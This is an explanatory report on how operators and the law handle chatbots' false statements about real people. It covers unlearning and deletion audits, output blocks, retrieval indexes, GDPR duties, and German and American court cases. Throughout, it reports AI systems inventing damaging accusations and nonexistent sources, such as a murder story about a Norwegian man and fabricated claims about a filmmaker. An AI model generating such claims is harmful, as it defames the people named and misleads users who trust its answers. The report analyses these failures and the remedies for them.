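The model's recall of facts left out of the request fell about as much as its recall of facts about other authors, so the loss came from general damage rather than from forgetting the person. Adding facts the model didn't know to the request barely helped remove the named facts and made the damage much worse. The model had nothing specific to remove for an unknown fact, so the procedure weakened whatever the model used to answer questions of that kind.

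This seems to conflict with the Enron result, where forgetting spread to details that nobody had named. A likely reason is that the Enron questions all followed one template, asking for a given detail about a given person, so a model can learn to stop answering that kind of question altogether. The questions about the invented authors are more varied.

Holmen might reasonably ask OpenAI to remove from its model the false story that he murdered his sons. If ChatGPT made the story up on the spot, it was never stored in the weights, and carrying out his request would damage the model without removing anything.

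Kim and colleagues suggest using the model's own output to list the facts to remove. They prompt the model for everything it can produce about a person, split the reply into single facts, and follow up on each one. If the reply includes a university, for example, they ask about the degree. They repeat each question several times and discard answers that keep changing. They keep false statements that the model repeats consistently, because users would keep seeing them. On TOFU, NPO with such a list left the probability of answers about the other authors at 0.68, compared with 0.35 using the benchmark's own list of target facts, but it removed the target facts less well (0.44 against 0.32).

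The procedure could miss a single false accusation. If the story changed each time, as ChatGPT's stories about Holmen's brother did, it would fail the consistency check and be left off the list. The operator would also have to compile a file on the person who asked to be forgotten. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to organise the facts in their experiments, so a company that copied their set-up might send that file to another company.

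### Auditing a deletion

A common test of unlearning compares the deleted records with records the model never saw. The auditor measures how familiar each record is to the model and computes the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen record from one group ranks above one from the other. At an AUC of 0.5 the groups look alike, and many evaluators take this as a sign that the model has forgotten the deleted records.

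In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested the check itself by giving two small models extra training on 1,000 records, then repeating the training without 200 of them. The second version shows what a perfect deletion of those 200 would look like, so it ought to score about 0.5. Both models scored 0.47 with scientific abstracts, but they scored 0.12 and 0.26 with passages from books, so the check would have failed a model that had never had the records in its extra training. The book scores were off because the comparison books came from a different population. When the researchers compared the deleted passages with unused ones from the same source, one model scored 0.52. They didn't try this fix on the other model.

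A score near 0.5 can also come from wrecking the model. Gulati and Wunder therefore required three things of each unlearned model:

- The AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The model's error on the deleted records has risen by at least half as much as it does under full retraining, while its error on the retained records has moved by no more than a fifth of that amount.
- Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is no more than 10 percent higher than before on retained and on fresh text.

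On the abstracts, where the check was valid, full retraining met all three conditions every time. Gradient ascent with retraining on kept records, NPO, and a third method called SCRUB each failed at least one condition at every tested setting. Four settings of gradient ascent had an average AUC in the right range and would have passed an evaluation based on AUC alone, but the resulting models were broken, and their perplexity on retained text had risen between 13-fold and 49 million-fold.

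The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and other settings might pass. The deletion also covered only the extra training, for which the researchers had a complete list of records. Most facts about people enter a commercial model in pretraining, where even the operator may not know which documents mentioned a given person.

### Blocking the output

An operator can stop a system from stating a fact without changing the model's weights. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error when it was about to write the name David Mayer. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Several other names caused the same error, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had earlier made up accusations about both men.

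Blocking a name is quick, and it works whether the fact comes from memory, a guess or a web page. But it hides far more than the false claim. When ChatGPT blocked the name David Mayer, it blocked everyone with that name. A block on a politician's name, like the filter OpenAI offered Max Schrems, would hide their voting record along with the falsehood.

A narrower filter would block one claim, such as any statement that Holmen killed somebody. It has to recognise the claim in every wording and language, but still allow news reports saying that ChatGPT invented it. The operator also has to keep a list of people and the worst things said about them, which would do great harm if it leaked. The filter is of little use in an open model, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without it.

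The available remedies reach different parts of the system:

| Remedy | Guess from the name | Fact in the weights | Fact on a retrieved page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the records | Stays | Goes, if the operator finds every copy | Stays |
| Unlearning | Usually stays | Harder to bring out, often still there | Stays |
| Output block | Hidden if the filter recognises it | Hidden if the filter recognises it | Hidden if the filter recognises it |
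| Deletion from the index | Stays | Stays | Goes from that index |

A narrow output block is probably the best immediate measure against a false accusation about a private individual, because it is the only one that still works if the model makes up the story again. However, it doesn't remove the data, which is what the legal right to erasure covers.

### When search brings the fact back

Unlearning changes what a model can state from memory. If the system then searches the web and finds a page that states the fact, the model repeats the fact. Developers generally want a model to use the documents it retrieves, so this isn't a technical failure, but the person who asked for erasure still sees the same statement, now with a citation.

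Xu and colleagues trace where a fact can survive outside the model's weights. A retrieval system stores passages in its index, along with lists of numbers that represent their meaning (embeddings), and it may keep finished answers in a cache. An old address can pass from a record into a summary and then into a cached answer. If the operator deletes only the record, the address remains in the summary and the cached answer. A backup can later restore a deleted address, as can a crawler that revisits the original site. The next version of the model may learn it again if nobody removed the page from the training text.

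Chatbots that remember earlier conversations have the same problem on a smaller scale. Xu and colleagues describe an audit in which researchers planted invented secrets in 50 chat histories and then deleted the original messages. With Gemma 3, an open model from Google, up to 20 percent of the secrets still came out through summaries the system had written earlier. Rewriting the summaries cut this to 11 percent, and deleting both messages and summaries cut it to zero.

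An assistant's memory can reveal a fact about a user even when no entry states it. *MemCut* (2026) took 456 facts that users had disclosed and deleted the message disclosing each one from several kinds of assistant memory. The assistants then answered fewer questions about the facts correctly, but 85 to 99 percent of the facts could still be worked out from other entries. For example, a user who deletes the message announcing a pregnancy may leave behind a question about prams and a reminder to call the midwife. *MemCut* then removed more related entries for each fact, and 48 to 86 percent of the facts could still be recovered.

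Facts should be easier to remove from models that keep them in a separate store, like the ones Feldman and colleagues built. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) found that they largely are. After the auditors deleted a fact and all its aliases from the store, almost none of the remaining correct answers came from the weights. Instead, the model reconstructed these answers from other entries with similar embeddings. This is relatively good news for the operator, who can inspect those entries and delete them too.

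### Is deletion from an index cleaner?

When an operator deletes a document from its own index, the system should stop retrieving it immediately. Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ghost Echoes*, using invented patient records in five database systems. They made sure that a query returned a particular record first, then deleted the record and ran the query again. In all 270 trials, the deleted record was missing from the top 40 results.

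They nevertheless conclude that deleting a record leaves traces in the database. Many of these databases store records as a graph, in which each record links to its nearest neighbours and a search follows the links. Adding a record changes the links around it, and deleting it later doesn't necessarily restore them. A search might therefore return the neighbours in a different order than if the record had never existed. This is a reasonable worry, but their experiment doesn't measure this effect.

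Their main measure, drift, is the distance between the average position of the top five results before deletion and the average position afterwards. The earlier five include the deleted record and the later five can't, so at least one result has to change. If the other four stay the same, the drift is

drift = distance between the deleted record and its replacement ÷ 5

Drift is above zero even after a perfect deletion, unless the replacement is identical to the deleted record. In the paper's worked example, two of the three results stay the same and a new one replaces the third, so the whole drift of 0.188 is the distance between the old record and the new one, divided by three. Crossing out the same entry in a handwritten list would give the same number.

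On this reading, the experiment's median drift of 0.152 implies a distance of about 0.76 between the deleted record and its replacement. That corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.71 (identical records would score 1), which is unremarkable for two fairly similar patient records.

The comparison that Mukkuzhi and colleagues rely on has the same flaw. As a control, they deleted a different record from the same neighbourhood, always one outside the top five. Perfectly deleting such a record leaves the top five unchanged and produces no drift, so it is unsurprising that the target's drift was larger in 53 of 54 pairs. They also report that rebuilding the whole index didn't remove the drift, which counts against their interpretation. A rebuilt index has no old links, so the remaining drift is more likely to come from the record's absence than from any trace of it.

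A fair test would build two indexes from the same records in the same order, one without the target and one where the target was added and then deleted. Any difference between their results, beyond the variation between repeated builds, would be a real echo. Mukkuzhi and colleagues correctly write that nobody can observe the never-inserted case in a deployed system, but they ran their main experiment on their own database with invented records and could have built that case there. A small echo may well exist. Nobody would find the deleted record in it, and at worst it might cause an answer to include a slightly less relevant neighbour.

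Deleting a record from an index is thus much cleaner than unlearning, as the index swap with world leaders suggested. The operator can identify the record, remove it in seconds and confirm that it is gone, and answers about other people don't get worse. But deletion doesn't affect copies on other sites, summaries and caches, or the model's weights. A chatbot that searches the web through another company's index can only exclude the page from its own answers.

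### What would count as proof

The strict definition of erasure compares two training procedures. The unlearned weights must follow the same probability distribution as weights trained without the data, and Xu and colleagues stress that giving the same answers to a finite list of questions isn't enough. No one can establish this for a commercial chatbot by questioning it. A weaker standard, which an operator could actually test, compares behaviour:

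residue = P(claim | erased system) − P(claim | system that never had the data)

If a model trained without data about the woman with the Portuguese surname outputs that she speaks Portuguese in 70 percent of runs, a model from which her data has been completely erased should do so at about the same rate. A rate of zero would suggest that the operator had suppressed the answer. Proof of erasure would not have protected Holmen, because a system with no data about him could still generate a false claim that he committed murder.

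A convincing test would first show that the system stated the claim before the removal, because otherwise the claim's absence afterward would not be evidence that the removal worked. The tester would then use many phrasings, with search on and off, and try hard to elicit the claim. If it appeared in none of 3,000 runs, the tester could be 95 percent confident that its rate under those conditions was below 0.1 percent. The tester would also have to check that the system still gives the facts that should remain, especially those about namesakes, and repeat the test after the operator rebuilds the index or releases a new model.

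Auditors won't be able to test some of the routes by which a removed fact could return, and Xu and colleagues propose reporting these as untested instead of leaving them out. If there are five routes, and an auditor tests four and finds that the fact doesn't return by three of them, the operator has tested 80 percent of the routes and passed on 60 percent. The operator can't raise the 60 percent by declaring the fifth route irrelevant.

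The system that never had the data is the hardest part to supply. Gulati and Wunder suggest retraining a few times to validate the audit, rather than for every request. To reduce the expense, a company could use a small model and plant invented people in its training text. It would train one copy with them and one without, run its usual unlearning procedure on the first, and see whether an auditor could tell the two apart. If the auditor could, that would show that the procedure doesn't erase people even when the company knows every document that mentions them, though passing the test wouldn't prove that the company had erased any particular real person from its largest model.

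## Who must correct a false statement: courts and data protection law

Even if an operator can't remove a false claim from a model's weights, the law may require it to stop the system from repeating the claim. In Europe, data protection law gives people rights over information about them, whether it is true or false. Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation, and German courts offer similar protection through a general right of personality. European regulators have so far decided almost nothing about false chatbot answers. Courts have decided more, and some of their reasoning depends on which pages an answer cited.

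### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable living person. Most of its duties fall on the company that decides why and how to use the data. Five of these duties matter most for false statements.

| Duty | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, Article 5(1)(d) | Take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay |
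| Access, Article 15 | Give people a copy of their data, with any available information about where it came from |
| Rectification, Article 16 | Correct inaccurate data, and complete incomplete data, when the person asks |
| Erasure, Article 17 | Delete data it no longer needs or used unlawfully, with exceptions such as freedom of expression |
| Accountability, Article 5(2) | Be able to show that it follows the principles, including accuracy |

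A company normally has one month to answer a request, or up to three if the request is complicated. While the company checks whether disputed data is accurate, the person can require it to restrict its use of that data. It would presumably have to keep the disputed claim out of its chatbot's answers until the check is finished. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

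How accurate personal data must be under the GDPR depends on why a company uses it. Chatbot companies can therefore argue that an occasional false sentence may not be a breach if the purpose is to generate plausible text and the screen warns users about mistakes. In May 2024 a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, provisionally disagreed. It thought users were likely to take answers about people as fact, and that warnings alone were not enough. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, also says that a disclaimer "does not make the law go away".

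Another possible defence is that an invented statement isn't personal data. Meyerdierks and Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, consider this the harder question, and their answer depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. ChatGPT's story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen looks factual by that test, since ChatGPT gave it in answer to a question about who he was and included his full name and home town. A crime story that a user had requested, with a villain who happened to be called Holmen, would look fictional.

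### Asking where a claim came from

The right of access ought to help people like Max Schrems, who wanted to know where ChatGPT got his date of birth. A settled Irish case shows how little that right can produce when the answer comes from the model's memory. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a complaint from a person who had approached the Dutch regulator. In June 2023 this person asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used in training and the names of the third parties that had supplied it.

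OpenAI eventually handed over the data it held and explained that it trains on publicly available information from the internet. When the complainant objected, OpenAI replied that its training data is not linked to particular identities and that, unlike a search engine, it has no index for finding what relates to one person. It said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but would not find every mention of the person that way. It said it had searched for the complainant's address and found nothing. It promised to filter the complainant's verified details out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

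The Irish regulator considered the dispute resolved and asked the complainant to object if they disagreed. It heard nothing and closed the case in May 2025, nearly two years after the original request. The complainant was left without the name of a single website, and closing the case was not a finding that OpenAI had complied with the law.

An email address is also a poor search term for this purpose. A newspaper article about Holmen would contain his name and perhaps his town, but almost certainly not his email address. Searching for his name would work better, but it would also return results about other people with the same name, and OpenAI would have to work out which results were about him.

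Under the GDPR's right of access, a company must disclose only "available" information about a source. If there is no record of where a model learned a fact, the company can argue that nothing is available. This leaves a company that keeps good records worse off than one that keeps none, because it has something to disclose. When a chatbot retrieves a page and stores its address with the answer, the company clearly has information about the source. A rule requiring a source would therefore make the existing right of access much more useful, at least while the company kept the record.

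### Do the weights contain personal data?

People's right to demand changes to the model itself depends on whether its weights count as personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that they do not, because a language model stores fragments of words and statistical relations between them, not information about identifiable people. On that view, the rights of access, correction and erasure don't apply to the model, but they do apply to what users enter and what the system answers.

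The EDPB rejected such a general rule in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish regulator had requested. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the opinion the first Europe-wide framework on the subject. The EDPB says regulators must decide model by model. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that somebody could extract the training data about people from it or obtain such data through ordinary questions, even unintentionally. Regulators must consider every method that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

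In 2024, California's AB 1008 amended the state's privacy act to specify that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The act gives people rights to correct and delete personal information, but it excludes much information that is already public. It may therefore cover a false statement that a model generated about someone but not a fact that the model learned from a newspaper.

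The experiments on memorisation support the EDPB's approach, which is based on what people can extract from a model, better than Hamburg's, which is based on the format of the weights. When GPT-4o gave a famous person's date of birth in Staufer and Morehouse's test, it was usually right, so the chance of getting personal data out of that model with a simple question was not insignificant. The same model held very little about most private individuals.

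The dispute over whether model weights contain personal data affects which remedies suffice more than whether an operator must correct a false statement. All sides agree that an answer about a living person can contain personal data, so the operator's duties apply to the answer whatever the status of the weights. They apply in Holmen's case, for example, even though the murder story may never have been in the weights. Under Hamburg's view, an operator could comply by keeping the false claim out of its answers. noyb argues that the GDPR covers data inside the system as much as data the company shares, so hiding a false claim is not enough. If regulators agree with noyb, operators could be ordered to delete information that they can't reliably delete, because current unlearning methods often leave it in place.

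When a chatbot answers from a retrieved page, the operator can't easily make Hamburg's argument, because a stored page that names someone is an ordinary record about that person.

### Complaints that went to Ireland

noyb's first complaint, about Schrems's date of birth, has moved slowly. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, the organisation filed it in Austria in April 2024. The Austrian regulator tried to arrange a settlement the next month and planned to send the complaint to Ireland if that failed. In June 2024 OpenAI answered the request for access, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. By January 2025 the complaint was with a unit of the Irish Data Protection Commission, and noyb still listed it as pending in late 2025.

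The second complaint, for Holmen, went from Norway to Ireland in the same way, and noyb listed it as pending in about November 2026. In it, noyb asks for an order to delete the false output, an order to adjust the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results, and a fine. Deleting the output may be the easiest request to grant and the least useful, because ChatGPT writes a new answer each time.

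Both complaints ended up in Ireland because of the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule. A company that handles data across borders deals mainly with the regulator in the EU country where it has its main European office, and OpenAI's main European office is in Dublin. The same rule ended the most prominent European case against ChatGPT.

In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) explains that the authority objected to, among other things, the legal basis for training, the privacy policy, the lack of age checks and OpenAI's failure to report a data breach. OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision after considering only one, that Italy no longer had the power to decide.

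The outcome depended on timing, because the Irish regulator had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, nearly nine months before the fine. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which pending cases move to the new lead regulator if no authority has reached a final decision. The court added that if competence depended on whether a violation had ended, an authority would have to examine the violation before knowing whether it had the power to do so.

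The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, and the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. None of the violations the firm lists concerns the accuracy of answers, so the Italian decision would have given Schrems and Holmen little guidance even if the court had upheld it.

In March 2026 the Cross-Border Data Forum noted that no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, but that regulators had changed companies' behaviour without fining them. After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training. Ireland persuaded Meta to delay training on public posts by nearly a year, and got X to stop using Europeans' posts to train Grok. These measures mostly concerned what goes into a model and did little for people a chatbot had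 already made false statements about.

That emphasis continues in the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which covers five years of supervising AI. Its chapter on AI technologies has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy. The report concerns supervision, not individual complaints, so it can't be used to predict how the regulator will decide noyb's two cases.

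### An answer without a source

Courts have moved faster than regulators, partly because a plaintiff can choose where to sue and doesn't have to wait for a lead authority. The best-known American case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, concerned an answer from memory. In 2023 a journalist gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. That version of ChatGPT couldn't open web pages, so it made up a summary in which the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host with no connection to the case, of serious wrongdoing.

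In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) discussed that decision because Google had relied on it. According to Google, the Georgia court asked whether a reasonable reader in that context would have been misled, and whether the person who received the answer believed it. OpenAI had shown that the recipient, a journalist, saw warnings about mistakes, and the journalist had not believed the accusation.

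Walters also had to show that OpenAI was at fault. American law requires a public figure to prove "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could make things up. The court found this insufficient because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. He also hadn't asked OpenAI for a retraction before he sued.

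The decision protects unsourced answers less broadly than it may appear to, because it depended on a sceptical reader who could check the accusation and who told nobody else it was true. A neighbour who looked up Holmen and believed the murder story would give very different evidence. Private individuals also have an easier case to make, because many American states require them to prove only negligence.

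The lack of a source probably helped OpenAI a little. ChatGPT had just told its user that it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit, which made its summary look unreliable. If ChatGPT had displayed the lawsuit as a source beside the false summary, OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that no reasonable reader would take the summary seriously.

### An answer that went beyond its sources

The Munich Regional Court I case (LG München I, 2026) concerned a false answer with citations. It involved a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. In January 2026, when a user typed the publisher's trading name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and other dishonest practices. It had connected the publisher with unrelated companies. Another overview, later corrected, similarly linked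 the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac to another man's crimes.

The first page the overviews cited was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it did not mention the plaintiffs. On 28 May 2026 the court ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

German courts normally treat a search engine as an indirect contributor to harm. It is liable for a linked page only if it fails to act after somebody has told it about an obvious violation. The Munich court instead treated the overview as Google's own statement, which made Google directly liable. It gave three main reasons:

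1. The overview used its own words and structure. It answered the query with "Yes", listed the features of the supposed scam under headings, and told readers what to do. Google alone controls the system that produced this text.
2. "Above all", the overview made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, such as the connection between the publisher and the other companies.
3. The usual rule for search engines would leave a gap in protection. The plaintiffs could not sue the linked websites over a claim those websites had never made. If Google also had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a false claim that took some work to disprove.

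Google argued that sensible users understand from the links that the content comes from other websites, and can check it there. The court accepted that users can check, but held that this doesn't excuse the speaker. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline. German courts have long held publishers responsible for a front page that makes a complete statement by itself, even if the article inside corrects the impression. The court also observed that the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

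This answer is a persuasive description of how people read, and it limits what a source requirement can achieve. A link lets a careful reader discover an error, but the operator can't use the link to shift responsibility to a reader who doesn't click.

The court considered whether an operator should have to check an overview only after a complaint, but left the point open because the publisher had complained. The publisher's lawyers had emailed Google on 2 February 2026. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers used its online form. It adds that a search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and that Google asked for more information on 24 February. The LG München I judgment also records that a later overview warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.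 Google could evidently produce an accurate answer, but the court saw no guarantee that the false one would not return.

The court said that after a complaint, Google had to compare its text with the linked pages even when the violation wasn't obvious at first sight, because it could do so without contacting anybody. An operator that saves the pages used for each answer could make that comparison in minutes.

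PPC Land adds that Google had to prove the damaging factual claims true and could not. Customer reviews complaining about poor service did not show that the publisher tricked people into subscriptions. The publisher supplied a trade association's sworn statement that the publisher had no connection with the other companies. This burden of proof matters a great deal to private individuals, who rarely have a trade association to vouch for them. It is close to the rule for American credit agencies, which must delete an item they can't verify.

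The ruling supports only limited conclusions. It is an interim order, from proceedings in which sworn statements can replace full evidence. The court awarded no damages, and the German provision did not require it to find Google at fault. The plaintiffs also lost on two minor claims, so Google paid 80 percent of the court costs. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026).

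The plaintiffs were also companies, so the GDPR did not apply. An individual in the same position could probably use the same reasoning, since the court derives a company's right to its reputation from the personality right of individuals. That person could also complain to a data protection regulator, though on present evidence going to court would be much quicker. The Munich publisher got its order within four months of its first letter.

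### When every statement has a link

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for Google in another case about its AI Overviews. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) compares the two. A perfume maker had objected to overviews that named its brands while recommending cheaper imitations and linking to shops that sold them. The Berlin court found that the overviews merely reflected the ordinary search results and linked each statement to the result it came from. The court concluded that users would therefore see the text as presenting information from other websites, not as Google's own advertising.

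The two cases are consistent with a rule that protects operators only when the cited sources support the answer, but they don't establish that rule. The Berlin court was deciding whether Google had used a trademark in its own commercial communication, which is a narrower question than who is responsible for a false accusation. The perfume overviews were also apparently accurate, so the court didn't have to decide who is responsible for an error.

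The Munich court's first reason could also apply to an overview with perfect citations, because every overview puts its sources into new words. The law firm SKW Schwarz reads the judgment this way and warns that independent processing of search results may be enough for direct liability. Grünecker, another law firm, objects in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that search engines have always ranked and organised information automatically. It doubts that writing the result in sentences should make a search company an author, and fears that such a rule would encourage companies to block too much. The objection has some force against the court's point about wording, but much less against its point about unsupported claims, since an ordinary list of results can't contain a claim that no page makes.

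Other German courts have reached similar conclusions on different legal grounds. Vetrugno lists three in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that an operator could be liable for an AI Overview under competition law, but dismissed the claim because the overview turned out not to be false. The same month, a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a claim that a chatbot had invented. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm found a comparable duty under the law on unfair competition and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. That appeal may produce the first ruling that binds lower courts in practice, although it won't be about a person's reputation.

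### Invented sources and earlier warnings

*Starbuck v. Google* is an American case with features of both *Walters* and Munich. Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, alleges that Google's AI products made 22 false and seriously damaging statements about him between August and October 2025 and cited sources that did not exist. Google does not argue that the statements were true.

On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case, without finding that Google had defamed anybody. At this stage a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and decides only whether he could conceivably win. Adams also didn't have to decide whether an AI system's output can be defamatory, because Google had agreed to assume for the motion that it can.

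One allegation shows how low this standard is. Starbuck relied partly on a figure of 2,843,917 users, supplied by Google's own chatbot, to show that other people had received the statements. Google replied that he could not reasonably accuse the chatbot of constant falsehood and then rely on its output. The judge allowed the figure because the system might have tracked such things and reported them correctly. The figure is very weak evidence because a language model can make up a precise number as easily as a false biography, and Starbuck will need Google's actual records. He also alleges that two people approached him after reading false claims, which is better evidence if he can identify them.

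Starbuck's warnings to Google may matter more. He complained publicly in December 2023 about an earlier Google chatbot and then corresponded with an employee, who wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help. He sent letters to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 statements dates from 14 August. Adams considered it possible that the letters identified the same claims as the later statements and that the responsible people at Google did nothing, which could help prove actual malice. In *Walters*, nobody had shown that OpenAI had reason to expect the false answer.

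The judge had not seen the letters, so their contents could still weaken the case. Starbuck will have to show by "clear and convincing" evidence that particular people at Google knew the statements were false or ignored obvious doubts. Google can raise its disclaimers again once the court has evidence about what users saw.

Adams also noted that courts have treated invented sources as possible evidence of malice. Those courts were considering human writers, who usually know when they have made up a source. A language model can invent a reference without anyone at the company knowing. But once the company knows that its product invents references about a particular person, it will find it harder to plead ignorance.

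### What a citation changes

These cases differ in law, remedy and procedural stage as well as in how the system produced the answer, so a citation can't alone explain their results. A citation does affect whom a person can ask for a correction and how the operator can defend itself.

| How the answer was made | Who can correct the false claim | The operator's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, with no source | The operator | No reasonable reader would rely on it, or the company was not at fault |
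| From a cited page that makes the false claim | The page's publisher and the operator | It only passed on what somebody else had published |
| With a cited page that doesn't make the claim | The operator | In the United States, that the company was not at fault |

A citation gives an operator the most protection when the cited page makes the claim. In Germany, the operator can then argue for the milder rules that apply to search engines. EU data protection law has a similar rule for ordinary search results. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), the Court of Justice held that a person who asks a search engine to delist a page for inaccuracy must supply evidence that the page is clearly wrong, and the search engine doesn't have to investigate by itself. Whether an AI summary of such a page gets the same treatment is unsettled.

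American law is also mixed on this point. A speaker who repeats someone else's false accusation is generally as liable as the person who first made it, even if the speaker names the source, though states protect fair and accurate accounts of court proceedings. Section 230, a federal law, shields online services from liability for information that others provide. A chatbot that quotes a page has a better claim to this protection than one that writes its own sentence. Google didn't rely on Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck.

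An unsupported citation weakens the operator's position, because anyone can open the cited page and see that it doesn't contain the claim. In Munich, the law firm's article helped the publisher in this way, although the publisher also needed the trade association's sworn statement to show that it had no connection with the other companies. A person who sues over an answer from memory has no cited page to use as evidence.

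OpenAI won with an unsourced answer and a disclaimer, which could give American companies a reason to leave citations out. The incentive is weaker in Germany. The Hamburg decision suggests that an operator is responsible for what its chatbot invents, with or without citations, and an operator that cites no source can't argue that it was reporting somebody else's words.

Notice of an error then changes what the operator has to do. Under the GDPR, a request for correction starts a one-month deadline. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a complaint obliges the operator to compare the answer with its sources, even if the error isn't obvious. Notice has the greatest effect where fault is hardest to prove, as in an American defamation case, where it can turn an unforeseeable mistake into one the company knew about.

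A useful notice would contain the question, the exact answer, the date, the cited pages and an explanation of what is wrong. The date and pages matter because the answer may have changed by the time the company reads the complaint. An operator could put a button for reporting false claims beside each answer and attach all of this automatically. But the button would help only people who see the answer, and Holmen saw the one about him because he happened to ask.

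An operator notified of a false accusation also has to do more than remove one sentence. The order against Google covers the claims as two particular overviews presented them, but a language model can express the same accusation in many other ways. If the operator only waits for the next complaint, the person accused has to keep searching for their own name to find out whether the accusation has returned.

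## Does a recorded source make disclosure decisions easier to audit and correct?

An operator could take over much of that searching if it recorded how its system produced each answer about a person. When a newspaper corrected an article, the operator could look up every answer that had cited it. Such records are much more useful when the system retrieves pages, because the record of an answer from memory lacks the most important information, including the source. But somebody still has to read the records, and ordinary users seldom check even the sources they can see.

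### What the record should contain

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a book on managing data for AI systems, lists what a record of retrieval should include: the retrieved passages, their source documents, how closely each matched the query, and the access filter in use. It also lists the user's prompt, the operator's prompt template and the model's configuration. An engineer could debug a search system with these records, but an auditor would need more to find out why a chatbot disclosed a fact about someone.

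| Field | What it holds | Error it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Exact wording, date, model version | The question already assumed the crime |
| Person | Whom the system took the name to mean, and the details that matched | Namesake error |
| Pages | Address, fetch date and stored copy of every page the system read | Outdated page, or a correction the system missed |
| Passage | The text behind each claim | Claim without support |
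| Rule | The disclosure rule that applied, and its version | A private individual treated as a public figure |
| Choice | State, qualify or withhold | Right rule, badly applied |

If a chatbot wrongly calls a woman a fraudster, it may have confused her with someone else, relied on an outdated page or made up the crime. The operator has to fix each of these errors differently, even though the user sees the same sentence.

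*From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns that visible citations are not a complete trace of what a system retrieved, so the record should cover more pages than the user sees. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes recording rejected pages alongside those used, which would expose cases where a filter had removed the only support for a claim. If the claim concerns an old conviction, the bigger worry is that the filter removed the only report of a successful appeal. The right test for this is whether contradictions between sources stay visible, which *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes as part of the score for research agents.

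Some designs also record the disclosure rule and the choice made under it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes receipts that store the policy applied in each case and the evidence used. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose logging approvals and waivers as separate entries and tracing every change to a retrieval index to a person and a time. With both kinds of record, an auditor could find out that a system had treated a bookkeeper as a public figure, and who had approved the rule that allowed it.

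A long log can still leave out whether the system identified the right person, which an auditor needs to know. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems, which include some used in recruitment. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a log can technically meet that requirement and still fail to support human oversight. An ordinary chatbot probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, so hiring software may have to keep better records about an applicant than a chatbot does.

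### A quashed conviction, with retrieval

Suppose a newspaper reported in 2009 that a court had convicted Odile Fennimarsh, a fictional bookkeeper, of fraud. An appeal court quashed the conviction in 2011, but the newspaper never reported this. In 2026, a shop owner asks a chatbot whether Fennimarsh is trustworthy. The chatbot answers that a court convicted her of fraud in 2009 and links to the article.

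Most of the record looks fine. The name, town and occupation match, the passage supports the claim, and the system fetched the page that morning. The rule allowed it to state convictions relevant to a person's work. But the article is old, and the system stated a 17-year-old conviction without searching for an appeal. An auditor could find both faults in a few minutes, and a correction would then take four steps.

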